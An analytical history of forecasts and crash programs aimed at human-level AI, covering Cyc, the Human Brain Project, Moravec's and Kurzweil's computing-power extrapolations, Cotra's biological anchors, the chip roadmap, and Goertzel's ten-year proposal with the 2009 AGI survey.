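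Cycorp's logicians found items for the list by looking at what writers leave out. In one of their examples, somebody leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". A reader knows that the wet head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns do not. A logician would enter that fact, then generalise it as far as possible, to the rule that every animal has one head and keeps it for life. Good generalisations saved enormous amounts of work. With a separate rule for each pair, such as one stating that a moose is not a mouse, Cyc would need about a hundred million rules to distinguish the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Cycorp instead gave Cyc the biological classification of species and one rule, that two groups are separate unless one falls inside the other.

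Lenat and Marcus illustrate the reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The software starts by assuming the opposite, that the person is not smiling, and combines its rules until they contradict that assumption:

1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so this person loves the girl.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so this person knows that she has walked.
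3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so this person is smiling.

The chain of steps also explains Cyc's answer, which is its great advantage over a language model. But each of these rules has exceptions. Cyc can produce arguments a hundred steps long, and if each step were 99% reliable and the errors independent, such an argument would hold only 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can go wrong. To guard against this, Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and prefers the more specific ones.

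Cyc's other difficulty was speed. Its general theorem prover could in principle work on everything in Cyc, but it was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out, and Lenat quietly turned it off about ten years before he died. Cyc ran instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, up from 20 in 1989, including one for balancing chemical equations and another for solving quadratics. When Cyc was too slow on a new customer's problem, the staff asked human experts what shortcuts they used, and often wrote another reasoner. This was sound engineering, but it meant that each new field could require more work from people, which a general intelligence is supposed to make unnecessary.

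Outsiders had trouble judging Cyc's progress. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) cites a 2015 complaint by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus that no one had published a systematic evaluation of it. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), which set out the case for a new DARPA program, calls Cyc impressive but finds that it had not become a generally useful common-sense service. Questions in ordinary language never quite matched Cyc's precise concepts, and developers found the system complex and hard to understand and use.

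Lenat died in August 2023, a month after his paper with Marcus appeared. In it, they conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough and that ChatGPT handled language better. They could also point to real uses. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for chains of biological causes that could explain statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. The results included predictions that researchers could check against patients' records.

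By then, language models had picked up much of the same knowledge from text, without anyone entering it by hand. *KNOW* (2024) argues that a model's training largely removes the need to encode basic truths, such as that the noon sky is blue, though the knowledge is inconsistent and hard to inspect. Lenat and Marcus argued that text is an incomplete source because people rarely write down what everyone knows, such as that cats can breathe, and the chatbots they tested in 2023 stumbled on questions of that kind. Even if they were right about those gaps, language models learned from text without the stage of hand entry that Lenat had assumed in 1984 must come first.

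More money might not have helped Cyc. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer.

### The Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, proposed copying the brain without first working out how intelligence works. He started the Blue Brain Project there in 2005 to reconstruct a rodent's brain in software. In a 2009 TED talk, he said a human brain could be built in ten years.

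Markram's Human Brain Project began in October 2013 as one of the European Commission's flagship research programs. Its official aims were broader than Markram's talk, covering neuroscience, medicine and computing, so it was never purely an attempt to build a thinking machine. Researchers planned to build its central simulation from the bottom up. They would write equations for the electrical behaviour of each type of nerve cell, place the simulated cells in the right layers, connect them, and run the simulation on a supercomputer. They expected it to behave like a brain if every part behaved like the real one.

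This approach produced its best result in 2015, when Markram's own group published a simulation of about 31,000 cells in a tiny piece of rat cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion, or 2.8 million times as many. Reaching that number would take a little over 21 doublings, or about 32 years if affordable computing power doubles every 18 months. The group had measured only a small share of the connections and filled in the rest with statistical rules. The simulated tissue produced patterns of activity like those in living slices, but it had not learned to do anything.

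Many neuroscientists had expected this. In July 2014 several hundred of them signed an open letter to the Commission. They called the project too narrow and badly governed, and objected in particular to its leaders' decision to drop research on cognition from the core plan. A mediation committee largely agreed, and in 2015 the project's board removed the three-person executive that Markram led. Most of the remaining money went into shared tools.

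The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. It had produced detailed three-dimensional brain atlases, chips modelled on nerve cells, models of individual patients' brains that surgeons were testing for epilepsy operations, and a permanent research service called EBRAINS. Its defenders regard these as the project's achievement, and for neuroscience they may be, but they are what one would expect from a large, ordinary research grant.

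### Comparing the causes

Poor management only partly explains why the four programs missed their goals, though it is a popular explanation for the American and European ones. Gallaire praised ICOT for holding to its technical vision for ten years, and Cyc had one leader and one idea for thirty-nine. Both were about as steady as research programs get, yet they missed their goals by as much as the others. If anything, their steadiness kept them on methods that were not working.

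Changes of goal also look more like a result of a program's trouble than a cause of it. DARPA gave up on AI in 1987 because the work was going badly, and the Human Brain Project switched to building tools after the field had lost confidence in its simulation. In Japan, the goal changed without any announcement from machines with nearly human intelligence to machines that were fast at logic.

That leaves the method, the science and the computers, which are hard to separate. The Japanese and Cyc teams, and much of the American program, assumed that intelligence consists mainly of explicit knowledge plus inference. The systems that later came closest to human-level AI instead learned from very large amounts of data. Even if DARPA had chosen this method in 1983, it would have lacked the computing power. The machine it hoped to build, at ten billion instructions a second, would have carried out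 about 3 × 10^18 instructions in ten years of continuous use. OpenAI needed about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, which is 100,000 times as many. With a hundred times the budget, DARPA would still have fallen short by a factor of a thousand. The text to train on did not exist in digital form either.

The 1980s programs used the wrong method, and the right one needed more computing power than was available. This supports using trends in computing power to predict when AI will arrive, because effort in 1983 could not supply the computing power that forty years of cheaper chips would bring. The support is weaker than it may seem, though, because nobody knew in 1983 how much computing power the right method would need.

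The Human Brain Project does not fit this pattern so well. It began a year after a neural network trained on graphics chips had won the leading contest in image recognition, so the method that later worked was already available, but Markram chose a different one. His main obstacle was that neuroscientists did not know how a human brain is wired or how much of the detail matters, and a larger computer could not have filled those gaps.

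Four failures are also weaker evidence than they appear. If four independent programs each had a one-in-five chance of success, all four would fail 41% of the time. These programs were not independent. The Fifth Generation provoked the American initiative and the consortium where Cyc began, and the three groups shared their generation's assumptions about how intelligence works, so their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than three. The programs are also a poor sample of focused research in general, because people remember them for how much they promised.

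None of these programs committed resources on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Cyc had about fifty people at its height. A believer in crash programs can argue that nobody has tried one at full scale, but Cycorp's experience with larger teams and the doubts of the AGI researchers surveyed in 2009 suggest that a bigger budget would have run into other limits.

The most useful comparison may be between two goals of the Fifth Generation project. ICOT set a date for reaching a target in inferences per second, which it could measure, and by Tarnlund's account it reached the target on time after starting a thousand times below it. The committee behind ICOT had set the same date for intelligence approaching a human being's, but it had no way to measure how far it still had to go.

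## Extrapolating computing power to the human brain, 1976 to 2026

A few years before Japan's Fifth Generation began, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec proposed a way to measure how far computers were from human intelligence. As a student at Stanford in the early 1970s he tried to make a computer judge depth from pairs of pictures, and found the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, far too slow for even this small part of what a brain does. He set out to estimate how much computing a brain does, compare that with what existing machines could do, and use the falling price of electronics to work out when computers would match the brain.

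### The crossing date

The calculation uses three quantities. B is the number of operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, C is the number that a fixed sum of money buys today, and D is the time in which C doubles. The wait is:

t = D × log2(B/C)

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, used human sight to estimate how far computers fell short of the brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. On those assumptions, people perform 10,000 such operations a second, each on a million-point image. The PDP-10 computer took 160 seconds to perform one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this to 100,000 because a computer can skip some of the work.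 He also estimated the power of the whole brain from the rate at which 40 billion nerve cells could switch on and off. This came to about a million PDP-10s, and he used that figure.

Moravec estimated that $1,000 already bought a microcomputer almost as powerful as a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought a thousandth of a brain's computing power. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, so the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every 18 months. At that rate, closing the thousandfold gap would take ten doublings, or 15 years, until 1991. He predicted ten years instead, because he expected mass production of microprocessors to cut prices a hundredfold in the first five.

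That forecast failed badly. By his own later figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) in 1990, about the speed of a PDP-10, so $1 million still bought only a thousandth of a brain's computing power. He had probably overestimated both the power of 1976 microcomputers and how far prices would fall.

### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's, because neuroscientists understood the retina's wiring better than that of the rest of the brain. A human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs used about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions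 a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which had just beaten Garry Kasparov, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak confirmation, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

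The economist Robin Hanson and the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg replied in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly specialised, so it may be a poor guide to the densely connected cortex. He counted the signals that pass between groups of cortical cells and got 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. Moravec answered that the retina might be more or less efficient than the rest of the brain, so his estimate could be too high or too low.

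The table shows the formula's results for both estimates and for a third that is a hundred times lower than Moravec's. Each calculation starts from the 500 MIPS available to an ordinary AI program in 1998.

| Power needed to match a brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 MIPS | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| 10^8 MIPS (Moravec) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
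| 10^10 MIPS (Sandberg) | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |

With an 18-month doubling time, a hundredfold error in the brain estimate B moves the date by 1.5 × log2(100), or about ten years. People whose estimates of B differ widely can therefore still forecast similar dates. An error in the doubling time can shift the date more. Changing it from 12 months to 24 delays Moravec's date by 17 years.

A change in spending has the same effect as a change in B. A program that spends twice as much on its computer reaches the crossing point 18 months sooner, and one that spends a hundred times as much reaches it ten years sooner. This helps explain how Moravec's forecasts changed. Moravec (2004) recalled most of them in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and the 1988 dates come from his book *Mind Children*.

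| Forecast made | Operations per second needed | Who would pay for the machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A program on the scale of Apollo, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A program like those of the nuclear weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10^13 | The buyer of a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | The buyer of a $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
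| 1998 | 10^14 | The buyer of a $1,000 home computer | Before 2030 |

Moravec put off his date by more than forty years, nearly all of it because he assumed a much smaller budget and raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. Going from about $3 billion to $1,000 cuts the budget by a factor of 3 million, which adds 21 or 22 doublings, or 32 years at 18 months each. Raising the brain estimate a hundredfold adds another ten years. Together, the two changes would move a date of 1984 to 2026. Moravec's first date assumed a crash program, and by the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody would pay for one. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available.

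The later hardware forecasts did well. In 2004 Virginia Tech built a machine from 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, that exceeded 10^13 operations a second, years ahead of Moravec's deadline. Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* (2009) reports that graphics chips then offered about 2 × 10^12 operations a second for $500, so a hobbyist could afford a machine of the kind Moravec described roughly a decade before he had expected. By 2025 a $2,000 Nvidia graphics card could perform about 10^14 operations a second. That price was about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, though it did not include the rest of the computer.

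None of these machines was intelligent when it appeared. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec expected robots with roughly a lizard's abilities to be vacuuming, dusting and taking out the garbage by 2010, and robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040. Robot vacuum cleaners were common by 2010, but no household robot could do the other chores. The observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning is now called Moravec's paradox.

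### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil extended the same curve further in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He put the computing power needed to imitate the brain's functions at 10^16 calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's 1998 figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much in the first half of the 2020s. He allowed a few more years for the software, and predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test, which he treats as proof of human-level intelligence, in 2029. He expected that by 2045, the year he gives for the Singularity, the machine intelligence created each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

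At the time, many computer scientists found this extravagant. In *The Singularity Is Far*, his review of the book, Scott Aaronson wrote that people might build superintelligent machines within a century, but he thought this less likely than technology enthusiasts commonly supposed. Kurzweil has not changed his dates. *The Prophet*, a New Republic review of his 2024 sequel, quotes him as still expecting people to extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045".

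In late 2026 his hardware date looks somewhat early. The Nvidia card falls short of 10^16 by a factor of a hundred in ordinary arithmetic and about three in the very coarse arithmetic that some AI programs can use. His 2029 date has held up better. It was an outlier in 2005, but by September 2026 the president of OpenAI was saying AGI had already arrived.

Kurzweil's record on other subjects is mixed. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had volunteers grade predictions from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. This is a reason to take his forecasts seriously but to rely on other people's assessments of their accuracy.

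### Where the program would come from

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence if someone knew how to program them. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the field's ideas at the time would produce it even with a billion times the processing power, though he granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

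McCarthy also suggested a test. By Moravec's own figures, the PDP-10 should be able to fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If vision lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate it in slow motion. This is a good reply to Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false". It is a weaker reply to another argument in the same essay, that researchers find good methods by trying many and comparing the results, because at nearly two days per image they could run fewer than 200 trials a year.

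Decades later McCarthy was still unpersuaded. In lecture slides that discussed Kurzweil's views, he answered "No" to his own question of whether there was a "Moore's law" for AI.

Hanson disputed Moravec's evidence that AI improves in step with computers. Moravec had cited chess, speech and handwriting recognition, but Hanson pointed out that many researchers had avoided these fields because they thought progress there was limited by computing power. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, as Lenat did with Cyc. Moravec's best counterexample was software for reading printed text. At 10 MIPS such programs relied on feature detectors that programmers built by hand, but above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, so computing power was replacing some of the programmer's work. Language models later used computing power to learn much of what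 people had entered into Cyc by hand. This supports Moravec on this point, although the models also needed an enormous amount of text.

Hanson asked why, if computing power sets the pace, we shouldn't fire most AI researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec worked through the idea with a simple model. A thousand researchers, each with a $100,000 workstation that doubles in power every year, get a machine fast enough for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million supercomputers get one in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, because discoveries depend partly on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". A concentrated program could easily lose its six-year hardware lead by trying too few ideas.

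### The argument from evolution

Moravec had a more basic reason for expecting the program to follow the hardware. Natural selection had produced intelligence more than once, without foresight. The common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had only a primitive net of nerves, yet both lines evolved large brains and eyes that form images. He compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers formalized the argument in 2010, reasoning that if evolution could produce human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably do it too, before long.

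In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) identified a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve will still live on a planet where it appeared, so we can't tell from our own existence whether evolving intelligence was easy or almost impossible.

How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories on which many observers exist. There would be far more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so this assumption strongly favours easy evolution even before any fossil evidence is considered. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to settling a biological question this way. Under the rival self-sampling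 assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. All of those observers evolved, whether intelligence evolves easily or not, so our existence alone does not favour either theory.

People who prefer the rival rule need evidence that our existence did not guarantee. Moravec's octopus is a good example, since humans would exist even if octopuses could not open jars. It suggests that evolution can produce a fairly capable brain without extraordinary luck. It is much weaker evidence about the last step to human intelligence, which as far as anyone knows happened only once on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the data are consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but rule out many particular ways it could have been hard. They think the evolutionary argument should still raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

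Even if intelligence evolves easily, engineers might not have enough computing power to copy the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what it would take to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, with about 10^25 neurons, their rough total for all the animals alive at one time. They put the requirement at 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second, although the inputs they list give a lower limit nearer 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16. They assumed that computing power would grow tenfold every 6.7 years, at which pace reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years and reaching 10^44 almost 190. Engineers could greatly reduce the requirement by selecting only for intelligence and skipping evolution's wasted effort, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. That difference amounts to 134 years at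 the assumed pace, so the method cannot predict a date.

### McDermott and Goertzel on Kurzweil

Kurzweil expected engineers to scan the brain in enough detail to copy its principles of operation, rather than rerun evolution. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, criticised this plan in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). According to a summary by Proulx (2007), McDermott objected that Kurzweil had not proved that a Singularity was coming, that a complete brain scan would not give us an understanding of intelligence, and that machines could not improve themselves without limit.

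The point about scanning matters most for a forecast, and it is partly right. A working copy of a brain would be a human-level machine even if nobody understood it, just as people can raise a clever child without knowing neuroscience. But builders who do not understand intelligence cannot tell which details the copy needs. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* notes that Kurzweil admits we have only a vague idea how human cognition works, and asks whether copying the connections between neurons would be enough or whether a simulation must also include their chemistry.

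B depends heavily on how detailed the neuron model must be. Shulman and Bostrom cite figures of about 1,000 operations per second of simulated time for a very simple model of a neuron, and a million to ten million times more for the most detailed models. At an 18-month doubling time, the choice between them moves the crossing date by 30 to 35 years. The Human Brain Project later faced the same uncertainty.

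Ben Goertzel replied to both men in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He agreed with McDermott that Kurzweil was too confident, and wanted Kurzweil's predictions to include confidence intervals. Given the uncertainty, he preferred to describe a range of possible futures, including steady progress and dead ends. But he took the Singularity seriously as a hypothesis and thought people might build AGI within the lifetimes of those then alive. He also doubted that brain scanning was the quickest route to AGI. A program controlling a talking parrot or a baby in an online virtual world could learn language from thousands of human players, and he thought such programs might succeed before anyone could emulate a full brain.

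The systems that came closest to human level by 2026 got much of their program by learning from data, not from brain scans or virtual parrots. McDermott was right that Kurzweil's proposed source for the program was doubtful, but with learning as an alternative source, this matters less to Kurzweil's date than it seemed to in 2006. Moravec had expected learning to play this role, writing in 1998 that it would become more important as computers grew more powerful.

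### From running a brain to training one

Learning complicated the calculation because a machine fast enough to run a brain may be much too slow to train one. At Moravec's 10^14 operations a second, a computer would need about 95 years to train GPT-3. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, therefore compared biology with the computation needed to train a model. Her report, known as "biological anchors", forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This standard differs from human-level AI, though a machine that met one might well meet the other.

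Cotra took about 10^15 operations a second as her central estimate for the brain, and used several comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train a similar machine. The lowest was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 operations. The highest, 10^41, was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. She also made estimates between these two, based on how much data artificial neural networks need as they grow. She weighted these possibilities, projected how quickly training would become affordable, and got a median date of about 2050.

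Training becomes more affordable as chips get cheaper, developers spend more, and better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Measured in doublings per year, these three rates can be added together. Suppose training requires a million times more computing than developers can afford, a gap of about 20 doublings, and cheaper chips and higher spending together close one doubling a year. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, they close another 0.4 doublings a year, and the wait is about 14 years. If they halve it every eight months, they close another 1.5 doublings a year, and the wait is eight years.

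Cotra's date was too late because her report underestimated algorithmic progress, according to Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a reading of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and the importance of scaling, the steady improvement of models as developers increase their training compute. But she assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years or so, and later measurements on language models put the halving time at about eight months. When she wrote, only one study had tried to measure this rate. It covered image recognition, and she rounded its figure toward slower progress.

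One wrong parameter may not fully explain the forecast's error. In an update published in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She gave about five reasons, and none of them was simply that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed. She had also estimated that an AI would be less efficient than a brain by a factor of about 300, based on comparisons of other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most of those comparisons would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040, so the estimate hardly depended on how good AI programs were in 2020. McCarthy had made much the same complaint to Moravec in 1976.

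Training runs passed Cotra's lowest anchor, 10^24 operations, by 2022 without producing a human-level machine. Her highest anchor is still far out of reach and will probably prove irrelevant.

### Moore's law as a plan

All these forecasts assume that computing will keep getting cheaper, and chipmakers have worked hard to make sure it does. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. Moravec wrote in 1998 that a pace like this had become "an industry given". Companies that wanted to grow tried to beat it, and those that fell behind lost business.

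Moravec's example was a scare in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on chips were approaching three micrometres. Experienced engineers published articles arguing that progress would soon stop because the features were barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and chips would soon produce too much heat. Solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and progress continued because companies spent enormous sums turning them into production methods once the need became acute.

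The industry later organised this response. In 1987 American chipmakers and the Defense Department set up Sematech, a research consortium, largely out of fear of Japanese competition. In 1992 the industry's US trade association brought together experts from companies, universities and government to write a national roadmap, and by the end of the decade Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined. The experts assumed that Moore's law would continue and worked backward to list the feature sizes, materials and equipment that manufacturers would need for each generation of chips, up to fifteen years ahead. They marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Suppliers for different parts of the process could then aim for the same date.

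The chip roadmap was a full plan, with milestones, deadlines and a list of missing pieces, and its deadlines came from a trend. Chip planners had advantages that AI planners lacked. Engineers could measure a feature in nanometres and knew how far they had to go, and each generation of chips earned money that helped pay for the next. During the 1990s, companies competing to beat the roadmap brought out new generations about every two years instead of every three.

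The last edition appeared in 2016. By then only a few companies could afford the most advanced factories, and they had less reason to share their plans. Individual processors were also improving more slowly than in the 1990s, and AI developers increased their training compute mainly by buying more chips.

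## Goertzel's case for a ten-year effort, 2006 to 2014

In a 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", Ben Goertzel argued for a ten-year effort to build human-level AI. He later turned the talk into an essay, and in 2014 he gave a book of his essays a similar title. Unlike the engineers who planned each generation of chips, he could not measure how far he had to go and did not have customers paying for every step.

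Goertzel argued that the date of the Singularity depends on what people do. People who expect to succeed are more likely to, so he thought that taking the ten-year goal seriously would help. He chose AI as the route because it depends more on thought than on slow physical experiments. Copying the human brain would have to wait until neuroscientists understood it, but a team could start designing a mind by other means right away. Few people had tried to do this directly, so slow progress in the past was little evidence of how hard it was. He concluded that someone should fund a dozen of the right people for a decade, or else a hundred independent teams.

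These premises are reasons to think the work might go quickly, but they do not justify an estimate of ten years. Justifying it would require a list of the remaining tasks with a time estimate for each.

Goertzel (2007) guessed that copying the brain would take until around 2040, but thought computer science methods could quite possibly produce a powerful AGI by 2020 with a concerted funding effort. His own system, Novamente, might do so in five years with enough money and if everything went right. He described 2020 as a number "not quite out of a hat", and remarked in the same talk that Microsoft could not say how long the next version of Windows would take.

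### Expecting success

Goertzel illustrated the power of expectation with a story about the mathematician George Dantzig. In 1939 Dantzig arrived late to a statistics class at Berkeley and copied two famous unsolved problems from the blackboard, mistaking them for homework. He found them a little harder than usual and handed in his solutions some days later.

Dantzig's story is a single case, and people tell it because he succeeded. If a thousand students had made the same mistake and 999 had given up, we would still hear only about him. His problems also turned out to need no mathematics beyond what he knew, so confidence helped him use tools he already had, but it could not have supplied a missing one. The leaders of Japan's Fifth Generation, the Strategic Computing Initiative and Cyc were also confident of success within about ten years.

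A weaker version of the premise is sound. If researchers and funders all believe that a goal is out of reach, nobody will pursue it, even if it is achievable. Confidence can get a project started, but it isn't evidence that the project will succeed.

Goertzel's other example was the Manhattan Project, which produced an atomic bomb in about three years. Its scientists had more reason to be confident than he did, because physicists had already split uranium atoms in the laboratory.

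### Thought, experiment and the brain

A programmer can test an idea faster than a biologist can test a drug, so Goertzel was right that AI avoids some delays. But he had learned early that thinking alone was not enough. In the 2026 podcast episode *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he told Liron Shapira that as a teenager he tried to write AI programs on an Atari with 16 kilobytes of memory. Programs that seemed like they should work did not work at all, and he realised that people do not solve problems the way they think they do.

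A designer who cannot trust introspection has to experiment, and some experiments need very large computers. OpenAI had to build GPT-3 to find out what a network with 175 billion adjustable values would do after being trained on much of the web. Goertzel's premise holds best for designs that a small group can work out on paper, but other designs have come closer to human level.

Goertzel's premise about neuroscience has held up better. The Human Brain Project ended without a simulated brain after ten years and about €600 million. But he presented only two options, emulating the brain or building a mind from cognitive science and conventional algorithms, and artificial neural networks fit neither well. They are based on a rough idea of the nerve cell and learn the rest from data, so their builders didn't need a map of the brain's connections.

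### A neglected subject

Baum and colleagues agreed that few people were working on the problem. They wrote that human-level AI had been a core goal of the field from the start but occupied only a fraction of the field's efforts.

Goertzel's group had worked on Novamente in their spare time since 2001, and by early 2007 they had written perhaps 40% of it and had three people working on it full-time. They used parts of the system in consulting work for clients including the US National Institutes of Health and the Army's intelligence command. These clients needed fairly simple software for finding patterns or analysing language, and none wanted to pay for the long, difficult work of building a system that could understand itself.

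Goertzel believed that funders had overlooked an opportunity, and he may have been right. But researchers may have left the subject because they saw no way to make progress, in which case the neglect suggests the problem is hard. His argument also depends on more neglect than there was. By then, Cyc's staff had worked on general common sense for more than twenty years, and Japan had spent far more money than Goertzel was asking for.

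### A dozen people or a hundred teams

In an online discussion around 2010, Goertzel estimated that $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether his design could reach human level. He also thought that $1.5 million a year, with care and without too much bad luck, might bring amazing results in as little as three years. The larger budget totals $100 million, about a quarter of what the Fifth Generation project cost.

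To fund a dozen of the right people, someone must first find them. In 2006 no funder had a reliable way to do that, because nobody had yet built anything close to a human-level machine. Funding many teams reduces the need to choose. If each of n teams has a chance p of success, and one team's result has no bearing on another's, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of a hundred teams independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

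The weak point is the assumption that the teams succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is an 80% chance that some obstacle will stop every team, such as computers that are too slow or an idea nobody has had yet. The teams have their 63% chance only in the other 20% of cases, so the overall chance falls to 0.2 × 63%, or about 13%.

| Teams | Chance of at least one success if teams are independent | The same with an 80% chance of a common obstacle |
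|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 13% |
| 500 | 99% | 20% |

The chance in the last column cannot rise above 20%, however many teams the funder adds. The calculation assumes that each team has a 1% chance when there is no common obstacle. If 1% is instead a team's overall chance, allowing for the obstacle, its chance when there is no obstacle must be 5%. At least one of a hundred teams would then almost certainly succeed if there were no obstacle, and the overall chance would be just under 20%.

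The 1% is a guess. If the true figure is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent teams succeeds is only about 10%. The hundredth team will probably also be weaker than the first.

Even so, a small chance of success can justify the funding. A hundred teams at $1.5 million a year each would cost $1.5 billion over a decade. Governments and companies have spent more than that on far less important goals, and a 13% chance of human-level AI might well be worth the price to anyone who expected the result to be good.

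### The AGI-09 survey

Goertzel asked his peers about funding in a March 2009 survey he ran with Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel. Of the 21 respondents, eleven were in academia, including six PhD students. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at large corporations, one was a senior administrator at a non-profit, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

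The questionnaire asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human beings. For each, respondents gave a best guess and the dates by which they would be 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident. According to AI Impacts, the median dates for passing the Turing test were:

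| Confidence | Median date |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2020 |
| 50% | 2040 |
| 90% | 2075 |

A typical respondent thus gave machines about a one in ten chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, the year Goertzel had named for a powerful AGI if the work was funded. The dates respondents gave also depend on the kind of test they imagined. Some asked how long the conversation would last, and the organisers encouraged them to think of an hour instead of five minutes, because a chatbot might pass the shorter test by trickery.

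Respondents agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but disagreed about the order of the rest. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test must hide its mental superiority. Another said that both needed the same kinds of intelligence, but that the test also required the machine to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third pointed out that better language processing might get a machine through a third-grade exam without giving it a third-grader's intelligence.

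That last comment has held up well, because it separates a test score from the ability that the test measures in people. In its September 2026 comparison, AGI Society uses results from earlier GPT models as its evidence on Turing's imitation game. It also notes that an internal OpenAI model more capable than GPT-6 Astra produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The first of these models arrived well before 2040, and, as in people, conversation came before great science.

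Besides their doubts about breakthroughs and administration, respondents had other reasons for expecting $100 billion a year to save only a few years. One expected massive funding to corrupt the field and suppress dissenting views. Another argued that researchers would build AGI with tools developed from earlier tools, and that these tools would need time to mature even in a crash program. Several mentioned the Fifth Generation project as a well-funded failure that followed a single paradigm.

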